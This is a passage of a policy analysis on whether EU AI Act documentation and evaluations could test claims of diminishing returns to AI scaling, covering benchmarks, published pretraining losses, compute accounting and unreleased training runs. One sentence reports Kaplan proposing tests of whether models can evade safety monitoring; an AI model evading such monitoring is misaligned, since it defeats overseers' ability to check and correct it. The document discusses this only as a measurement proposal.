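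Safety training also distorts capability scores. A model that refuses questions about pathogens scores badly on a test of biological knowledge, even if it could answer them. Under the Code, providers are expected to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which should limit this problem. But a provider that puts more effort into doing so for its newest model will record an improvement unrelated to scale.

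The chapter's examples of developments that could change the risks include scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities. A provider that found such a law should probably describe it in the model report, but the chapter doesn't require a fitted curve or the data behind one.

### Benchmarks and capability indices

The AI Office can look up many benchmark results without asking the provider for anything. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the Act already has a use for benchmarks, since Annex XIII lists them among the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model. For measuring returns, their best-known weakness is saturation: once models get nearly everything right, the score can hardly rise. A common way to describe this is

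score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (m − d))),

where m is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how sharply the score rises with ability. With s = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability takes it to 73 per cent. A model 3.5 units above the difficulty scores 97 per cent, and one more unit takes it only to 99. A developer that achieved the same gain in ability twice would seem to have gained 23 points and then two.

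The research institute Epoch AI uses this relation in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Enough models have taken several of the same tests that Epoch can use one scale for an old model that took only easy tests and a new one that took only hard tests. This solves most of the saturation problem, as long as somebody keeps writing harder benchmarks. That is becoming difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the non-profit evaluator METR, reports that the capabilities METR tests are getting harder to measure.

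The index is too imprecise to compare models released close together. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, a score of 155.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, a score of 156.2. The uncertainty range for the newer model runs from 153.7 to 159.7, so the gain could be several points or nothing. Scores clearly rise over longer periods. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored 158.6, and their uncertainty ranges are far apart.

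The spacing of the scale is a harder problem for anyone looking for diminishing returns. Epoch chose the scores for two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150), and the equation determines the rest. Nobody has shown that the step from 130 to 140 is the same amount of capability as the step from 150 to 160. If a developer's models gain ten points from one doubling of compute and five from the next, the returns have halved on this index, but they might be constant on an equally reasonable scale with wider spacing at the top.

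Test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer, also affects every benchmark score. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often improve the answers from the same trained model. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster at about the time when developers started spending more compute on answers, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to produce such steps. All of this happened within a few months, so the timing alone can't show which change was responsible. One of Epoch's measures, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

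The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. On the same index, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that each company was scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a chart of scores against training compute that pooled the two companies would make a change in training method look like a change in returns to compute. To tell the two apart, the AI Office would need to know how much compute each model used per answer in the benchmark. The Form's inference figure doesn't supply this, because the provider chooses the task and doesn't have to choose one from the benchmark.

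A developer could raise benchmark scores by changing the mix of training data, without using more tokens or compute. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports pretraining experiments in which models did better on standard benchmarks when the word frequencies in their training data were closer to those in the benchmark.

### What the Commission could measure itself

The Commission can also test models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists the access the Commission can request, including the source code, the model weights (the values of the parameters), the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that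 the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can have the provider turn off logging so that the provider can't see what the evaluators are doing.

That is more than enough to measure loss. An evaluator only has to run the model once over a test text. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a billion tokens of text, this takes about

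2 × 100 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP,

or one fifty-thousandth of the systemic-risk threshold. At 30 per cent utilisation, it comes to less than 200 hours of H100 time, though the evaluator would need many chips at once to hold a large model in memory.

Vladimir Ivanov showed in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the work is manageable for open-weight models. He measured the base versions of 19 reasoning models, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on the same collections of web text, code and other material. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, so none of them could have memorised it. He left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it didn't fit on his machine.

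With a closed model, the Commission would first have to decide which version to test. Loss in a scaling law refers to the base model, the model as it stands after pretraining. Later training changes the model's output probabilities, so a finished chatbot may predict ordinary text worse than its base model. Companies often don't release the base model, but employee-level access could include it. The Commission's guidelines would support a request for it, because they treat everything from the main pretraining run onwards as the lifecycle of a single model.

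The main constraint is the legal purpose of an evaluation. Article 92 allows one only to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, when the information the Commission has already requested under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level from a systemic-risk model. Studying whether scaling still improves models is not one of these purposes. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The AI Office might argue that it can't judge the risk from a provider's next model without knowing how fast capability grows with compute. That would be a reasonable argument for evaluating one model that it already worries about, but it would be much harder to justify measuring the loss of every large model on the market this way, which a study of returns would need.

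### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

In late 2026 two companies voluntarily published the kind of figure that the Form omits. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should compare models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards, and acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

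The chart covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on a fixed sample of its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. A private codebase suits this purpose because its text can't have entered the training data from the internet. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, one of them calls the internal code still the best held-out text they had. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later to 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From the first of these models to the last, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

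Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, illustrates the slow earlier decline with GPT-5.2, which was barely better than GPT-4 at predicting this text although OpenAI released it almost three years later.

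These figures are evidence against the claim that pretraining has hit a plateau, and Raschka (2026) reads them that way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. But they show improvement per year, not per unit of compute. OpenAI's chart gives no compute figures, and Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The scaling law shows why the missing axis matters. If the reducible loss R falls as a power of compute, the yearly drop in loss is proportional to R times the yearly increase in the logarithm of compute. Since R shrinks over time, a drop seven times as large requires that increase to be at least seven times as large, unless something else has improved. If OpenAI had been increasing its pretraining compute fourfold each year, it would have had to start increasing it by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, each year. That is impossible, so better methods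 or data would have to explain most of the change. If it had been increasing compute by only 30 per cent a year, it would have needed roughly a sixfold yearly increase, which is quite feasible, and the old scaling law might have held throughout.

gw (2026), a critic of METR's analysis, thinks OpenAI was close to the slow-growth case. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its technical problems and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. The AI Office, unlike outsiders, could test part of this explanation by comparing the published losses with the compute figures on OpenAI's Forms.

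Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and set out drawbacks of using loss to limit development. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models. The Japanese news site oaoage reports in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) that Anthropic, like OpenAI, used its own code as the test text.

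Anthropic revealed slightly more about compute. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had estimated. This upper limit for most of the group can't be matched to points on the curve, and it is less precise than the order of magnitude that national authorities can obtain for each model.

### Why losses from different companies are not comparable

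According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. One reason is that loss depends on the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor of their scaling law at 1.69 on their data. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 can be far below that floor because code follows strict rules and repeats itself, so its next token is usually easier to guess than the next word of a web page. Programming languages also differ, with Java generally easier to predict than Perl, so two companies' codebases would give different losses even for the same model.

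The tokenizer matters as well, because loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a file of 4,000 characters equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 1,000 for the whole file. If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 1.0. If the other's splits it into 800 longer tokens, its loss is 1.25. Dividing by the length of the text removes the difference. With one byte per character, both models need

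1,000 ÷ (4,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.36 bits per byte.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The two models' losses, 0.91 and about 0.904, are so close that the change could matter. If the new tokenizer produced 2 per cent fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4o's uncorrected loss would be about 0.018 too high, three times the recorded improvement. The error would make OpenAI's progress in that period look slower than it was, but it would not affect comparisons among later models that share the new tokenizer.

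Even with a common text and a correction for tokens, differences in training data would still affect comparisons of loss. A developer that adds more code to its training mix will probably predict code better without any increase in scale. Patel and Han (2026) ran into this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they rejected loss on a fixed text as a measure and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023) built the test collection Paloma to measure loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, instead of assuming that a model good at predicting one will be good at predicting the rest.

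There is still dispute over how much the choice of text distorts OpenAI's curve. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. Ivanov's results give some reassurance about using code. For the open-weight models he studied, losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed with the text he used. Losses on individual datasets were less closely correlated, which is a reason to prefer a broad mixture to one company's files.

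### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's most important objection is that pretraining loss doesn't register reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Faisal and oaoage report the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
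| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3 the loss hardly moved and the score rose by 22 points, a gain that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. (The internal index also differs slightly from the public one, on which o3 scores 147, so scores from the two versions shouldn't go on the same chart.)

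Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, those released a year later scored on average 6.9 points higher on the Epoch index (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, which suggests that about half of the progress did not show up in the loss. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

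Whether the omission is a fault depends on the claim being tested. Scaling laws describe pretraining, so ignoring reinforcement learning and test-time compute is an advantage when testing whether pretraining has stopped improving models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss would be misleading as a test of the broader claim that AI companies are getting less for their compute. A developer that used 50% more compute for reinforcement learning would record more compute on the Form and no improvement in loss, even if the model became far more useful.

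Loss can also mislead about the quality of a model's predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity need not be the more accurate one. For example, suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 90 questions and 0.1 on the other ten, for a loss of 0.33. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 95 questions and 0.001 on the other five, for a loss of 0.35. The second model is right more often but has the higher loss, because confident mistakes add so much to the loss.

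Kaplan's other objections are more about setting limits on loss than about measuring it. Developers could change a model's loss by altering how they train it or format the test, and a cap on loss could push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Ivanov's extreme example of the first problem, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. A company has little reason to manipulate its losses while it publishes them voluntarily, but it would have a reason if regulators used them to decide what it could build.

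Kaplan proposes tracking several measures rather than setting a single cap: a capability score such as the Epoch index, tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check figures for models that the public can't use. These auditors could run every company's base models on the same text and report the results in bits per byte. That would remove the differences in test text and tokenizer between the two published curves.

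## Which models and training runs are documented

Even if auditors could measure loss consistently, they would still need the right models to compare. Providers are required to document only the models they place on the EU market. Developers train far more models than they release, and the unreleased ones may perform quite differently.

### Models outside the duties

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. This excludes most training runs, including the small experimental ones from which companies fit their scaling laws. The largest of the 400 or so models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for their study had about 16 billion parameters, and they used at most about 500 billion tokens. Even a run that combined both maximums would take only

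6 × 16 × 10^9 × 500 × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is below the 10^23 that the Commission treats as an indication of a general-purpose model. If a company repeated the study today and released only one large model at the end, it would have more than 400 data points and the AI Office would have one.

The duties also don't cover models that never reach the EU market. The European Commission interprets market placement broadly in its guidelines, to include a model's first release in the EU through a programming interface, a download, a chatbot or a copy on a customer's own servers, whether or not anyone pays. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly ruling out use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider. The company would have to document a training run it didn't carry out, and might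 not know how much compute or data the run used.

It is harder to tell whether models that a company keeps for its own use are covered. According to the European Commission's list of frequently asked questions, internal use counts as market placement at least when it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. The Commission's earlier answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), go further by ruling out the internal-use exception for a systemic-risk model when the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this basis for covering internal models and a second one, which would extend "placing on the market" to any model that a provider makes available for use in its own business in the EU.

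Under the narrower rule, an internal model that works well is more likely to need documentation than a disappointing one, because a company has more reason to rely on it for its products. The company might still use a disappointing model as a teacher for a smaller one. The smaller model's Form could then list the disappointing model as a source of synthetic data without giving any figures for it.

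Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty under Article 53(2) unless they pose systemic risk. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model freely, so licences that forbid commercial use or require separate permission above a certain number of monthly users do not qualify. To qualify, the developer must also publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use, but need not publish the training compute or the number of tokens. Researchers can count an exempt model's parameters and measure its loss themselves, as Ivanov did, but for the other figures they depend on what the developer chooses to reveal.

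The exemption mostly covers smaller models, since it rarely applies above the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to that threshold after pretraining alone, and Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass it after about 16 trillion training tokens.

Providers of models released before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply. Mayer Brown's July 2026 update, written after the Digital Omnibus, gives the same date. This group includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its capability score was low given its loss, so its compute figure would be useful for studying returns to scale.

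Some gaps may remain after the deadline. The European Commission's guidelines let a provider omit information about an older model's training data if it is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, provided that the provider discloses and justifies the omission in its copyright policy and public summary. A provider that can no longer trace its sources may also struggle to give an exact token count. The guidelines don't address whether a provider must document a model withdrawn from the market before August 2027.

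### When a model counts as new

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run, which may follow smaller experimental runs. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The provider must keep one set of documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle.

A new product name therefore may not mean a new model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that they may share a pretraining run. If they do, the guidelines treat them as one model, even though capability rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. The AI Office could still see how much compute the company added between updates by checking the earlier versions of the documentation that signatories keep. Outsiders often can't tell which releases count as the same model, and the European Commission acknowledges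 that doing so may require non-public details of the training process.

The same rule extends the delay for older models. If a company released a model in early 2025, has since improved it with reinforcement learning, and launches the new version under a new name in late 2026, the company can still wait until August 2027 to document that version. A researcher who sorted models by release date would find unexplained gaps in the documentation of recent ones.

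The European Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

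If the original model took 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is a third of that, or 2.0 × 10^24. A company that uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for further training has no documentation duties as a model provider, while one that uses 2.4 × 10^24 must document only the modification. A researcher who plotted the modified model's capability against the documented 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of the total of 8.4 × 10^24, would overstate its efficiency by a factor of about 3.5.

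The one-third criterion doesn't apply to the original provider, which could use as much compute for reinforcement learning as it did for pretraining and still have the same model.

### How missing runs change the slope

A company has little reason to sell a model that costs far more to run than its predecessor and is hardly any better. It may cancel the training run early, keep the finished model for internal use, or release it under a more modest name. A modest name doesn't keep the model out of the records, because a new large pretraining run creates a new model whatever the company calls it. But the public may mistake the result of a disappointing large run for a minor update. If the company cancels the run or never releases the model, there may be no documentation.

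Suppose a company does five pretraining runs, each with twice the compute of the one before, and does not release the two models that fall short of expectations. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, each doubling of well-allocated compute should cut the reducible loss by about 10 per cent.

| Run | Training compute | Predicted reducible loss | Actual reducible loss | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
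| 1 | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.160 | 0.160 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.144 | 0.144 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.129 | 0.144 | No |
| 4 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.116 | 0.116 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.105 | 0.128 | No |

A researcher who knew the losses could fit a straight line to them on logarithmic axes. For the three released models the slope is −0.155, exactly what the law predicts. For all five runs it is −0.096, so each doubling of compute removes only about 6 per cent of the reducible loss. To halve that loss, the company would need about 90 times as much compute according to the first line and about 1,400 times as much according to the second.

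If the two failures had been the two largest runs, the documented models would stop at 4 × 10^25 FLOP and fit the scaling law perfectly. The AI Office would have no evidence about larger runs and might conclude that the company had chosen not to build a bigger model.

If run 5 disappointed because of a software fault or badly prepared data, its loss would be poor evidence of what 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP can achieve. A researcher studying the scaling law would then be right to exclude it, though an investor who wanted to know what a company typically gains from its spending would include it. To judge whether leaving the run out was justified, the AI Office would need to know why it fell short as well as its loss.

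Companies also hold back some of their best models, for safety or commercial reasons. Omitting strong models makes returns to scaling look worse than they are, so the missing runs don't all bias the slope in the same direction. But a company will usually release a strong model eventually, or a successor trained in a similar way, whereas a weak one may never appear. Over several years, the runs that stay missing are therefore more likely to be ones that show falling returns.

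### What the AI Office learns before release

The AI Office may still hear about some unreleased runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate cumulative compute before a large pretraining run starts, because they allocate computing capacity well in advance, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, they should keep monitoring their compute in case the model later crosses the threshold.

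In the example, the AI Office should therefore have received notifications for runs 3 and 5. It could compare them with the models on the market and see that two large runs had not led to a release.

A notification contains much less than the Form, though. The guidelines call for the compute estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the provider made it. They don't require the parameter count, the number of tokens or any test result. The estimate may also differ from the compute the company eventually used, especially if it stopped the run early. The notification section doesn't require a provider to report or explain a cancellation, so the AI Office would know that run 5 was missing but not that its loss was 0.128.

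It is also unclear whether a company must notify the European Commission of a run that it never intends to release. Article 52 places the duty on the "relevant provider", and a provider is by definition a company that places a model on the market. The Commission's answers about the guidelines describe the duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". According to Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, early notification helps the AI Office anticipate which models are coming to market. This wording fits a run that a company planned to release and later cancelled well, but a company that trained a model purely for research could reasonably argue that it had nothing to notify.

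Providers' objections to systemic-risk classification could produce much better evidence about disappointing runs. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that it should not count as a systemic-risk model because it doesn't match the most advanced models. The European Commission expects such a provider to submit actual or forecast benchmark results, which may come from scaling analyses. It also strongly advises including the number of parameters and training examples. Together, these are nearly everything a scaling test needs, and companies have most reason to submit them when a large run has produced a weak model. But they would also have a reason to present the model as weaker than it is, and a company that has cancelled a run has no need to contest a classification.

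Frontier companies seem to release most of their flagship models, which limits how much is missing. Of the 13 base models on OpenAI's chart, METR set aside only one as an unreleased internal model. The chart is weak evidence, however, because OpenAI chose which models to include and did not have to show runs it had abandoned.

The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protection. The list would help outsiders work out which products belong to the same model, but Article 52 doesn't require it to include compute figures.

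All of this relies on companies to report their own runs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others urge EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including claims about compute. For unreleased runs, the authorities would have to detect training that a company had not declared, which is harder than checking a figure on a completed Form.

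### Signatories and other providers

How precise the records are depends on which companies have signed the Code. Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories. The Commission does not explain the difference on the list, but it notes that some signatories may not appear immediately.

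OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on the list, so the Form's standard of two significant figures covers the developers of the leading closed models. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. If their models are on the EU market and no exemption applies, these companies must still document everything in Annex XI, but they can do so less precisely. If a company recorded its compute only to within a factor of two, a researcher measuring the effect of doubling compute would face an uncertainty as large as the doubling itself.

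The European Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the Code submit a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, which could show where their figures are less exact. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their practices. The Office could use such a request to ask for a more precise compute figure, so it could end up with information as detailed on these companies as on signatories.

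## Could the fields test a claim about returns to scale?

Suppose the AI Office had complete scaling figures for every large model on the EU market. It could plot how good the models are against what went into them and look for a change in the slope. For this to work, five premises would have to hold:

1. The recorded inputs are accurate enough to reveal a change in returns.
2. The inputs mean the same thing from one company to the next.
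3. The AI Office can attach an outcome, such as loss, to each model.
4. The documented models are a fair sample of the models that companies train.
5. The AI Office can separate the effect of scale from other causes of improvement.

The inputs are accurate enough to reveal a large fall in returns. The hardest problem is separating scale from other causes, because training methods and data are also improving fast. Estimates of how fast vary enormously.

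### Accuracy

How accurate the inputs must be depends on how much improvement extra compute should bring. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an answer, but its published constants are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these runs badly. DeepMind's researchers had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large for a typical run. Their fitting software had also stopped before it found the best values, as they later confirmed. The corrected formula is

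L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The correction also removes an inconsistency. The original formula gives an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, but DeepMind used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that DeepMind's advice on dividing compute between parameters and data holds up well.

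To get the return to compute, suppose a developer always divides its budget in the best way. With a for the parameter exponent and b for the data exponent, N then grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss R follows

R ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b)) = C^(−0.178).

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, to 10^(−0.178), or 66 per cent, of its previous value. The original constants imply a cut of about 30 per cent.

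Suppose the AI Office calculates this exponent from two models, and each recorded compute figure is off by up to the 30 per cent the Commission allows. In the worst case one figure is too high and the other too low. The table shows the exponents the Office could calculate if it knew the reducible loss exactly.

| Recorded difference in compute | True difference | Calculated exponent if returns are unchanged (0.178) | Calculated exponent if returns have halved (0.089) |
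|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.08- to 3.7-fold | 0.02–0.34 | 0.01–0.17 |
| 10-fold | 5.4- to 19-fold | 0.13–0.23 | 0.07–0.11 |
| 100-fold | 54- to 186-fold | 0.15–0.20 | 0.08–0.10 |

When the recorded figures for two models differ tenfold, the exponent can be off by up to about 27 per cent. The Office could still detect a halving of returns, because the ranges of possible exponents before and after it don't overlap. It could be certain of detecting a smaller fall only if that fall exceeded about 42 per cent. With a hundredfold difference, this threshold drops to 24 per cent. With a twofold difference, the figures are almost useless unless both come from the same provider and the same method.

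The order-of-magnitude figures that national authorities receive would not be enough to test such a claim. If an authority sees 10^25 for one model and 10^26 for the next, the true increase could be from almost nothing to almost a hundredfold. A 3.2-fold increase with unchanged returns removes as much of the reducible loss as a tenfold increase with halved returns, so the authority couldn't tell which had happened.

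All this assumes that the AI Office knows the reducible loss, which is the loss minus the floor. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.974, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.921. Subtracting the corrected floor of 1.817 from both gives the right exponent, 0.178. Subtracting DeepMind's original floor of 1.693 gives 0.09, so an analyst who used it with these losses would report that returns had halved when nothing had changed. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their floor. An error of that size changes the calculated exponent to 0.14 if the floor is too low, or 0.23 if it is too high, which is about as damaging as the worst case for compute. The AI Office would need to estimate the floor and the exponent together, from many runs, instead of taking the floor from somebody else's formula.

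### Differences between companies

Providers can count distinct or repeated tokens, include or omit public synthetic data, and leave out a teacher model's training when they distil it into a smaller one. Common accounting rules would fix much of this inconsistency, but companies also differ in how much they get out of the same compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation that relates a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. By their estimate, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from how they estimated compute.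 Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text, and their formula, 6 × N × D, leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

Pooling data from such companies can make returns appear to fall when they haven't fallen at either company. Suppose company A trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and company B, which is five times as efficient, trains one with 10^25. B's model is as good as one that A could train with 5 × 10^25, so A's model has only twice the effective compute of B's. If the exponent is 0.178 at both companies, A's reducible loss is only 12 per cent lower than B's. An analyst who fitted one line to the two models would calculate an exponent of 0.05 and conclude that returns had fallen sharply.

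Observational scaling laws, which researchers fit to existing models instead of training new ones, offer a way around this. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, group models into families, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, whose developers used the same training recipe at different scales. Each family f gets its own line:

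S = θ_f × log C + ν_f,

where S is capability, θ_f is the family's return to compute and ν_f is its head start. They derived S from ordinary benchmarks, using 77 models in 21 families. A single dimension, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three dimensions for about 97 per cent. Within each family for which they had compute figures, capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

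The method lets researchers combine data from different companies without assuming that the companies are equally efficient. It works well for predicting how models will do on difficult tasks from their scores on simple ones, which was Ruan and colleagues' purpose. They predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only weaker models, without needing to know its training compute.

Testing for a change in returns is harder, because θ_f has to be estimated from several models in the same family. A company's successive flagships usually differ in recipe as well as scale, so each is effectively a new family with one member, and one point is not enough to fit both a slope and a head start. Smaller models released alongside a flagship could supply more points, unless the company distilled them from it.

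Data for this kind of work are scarce. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a common capability scale but could estimate how much capability rises with compute for only three model families, all Meta's. A tenfold increase in compute raised capability by 0.41 units for the first Llama models, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units. The estimate fell by about 40 per cent from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, but Ho and colleagues don't conclude that Meta's returns to compute fell by that much. Each estimate rests on four models, and they are suspicious of the low Llama 3.1 figure, which they can't explain.

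The AI Office's records would help with this shortage because they would include the provider's own compute figure for each closed model, which researchers often have to guess. The Office would still need several models per recipe.

### The outcome and the sample

The AI Office could find an outcome measure for many models without the provider's help, since benchmark scores are public and two companies have published loss curves, but the result could depend on which measure it chose. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, while two capability indices show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR published this hypothesis in a research note, which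 it reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, two analysts with identical compute figures could reach opposite conclusions about the same year because one used loss and the other used an index.

Companies can also keep disappointing training runs out of the sample by not releasing the models. Even a complete sample might be too small, because models vary so much for reasons unrelated to scale. After allowing for the developer and the release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

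If these differences follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, two models from the same company would typically differ in efficiency by a factor of nearly eight. Comparing two models with a tenfold difference in compute would then provide almost no evidence about returns, and the 30 per cent margin on the compute figures would hardly matter. To distinguish normal returns from halved ones with reasonable confidence, the AI Office would need about 19 models spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, which is more than most companies release.

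This is probably too pessimistic for flagship models. Mertens and colleagues' sample includes small and specialised models, and the spread in MMLU-Pro scores partly comes from fine-tuning, which wouldn't affect the loss of a base model. It is still a good reason to prefer loss for a test with only a handful of models.

### Scale and better methods

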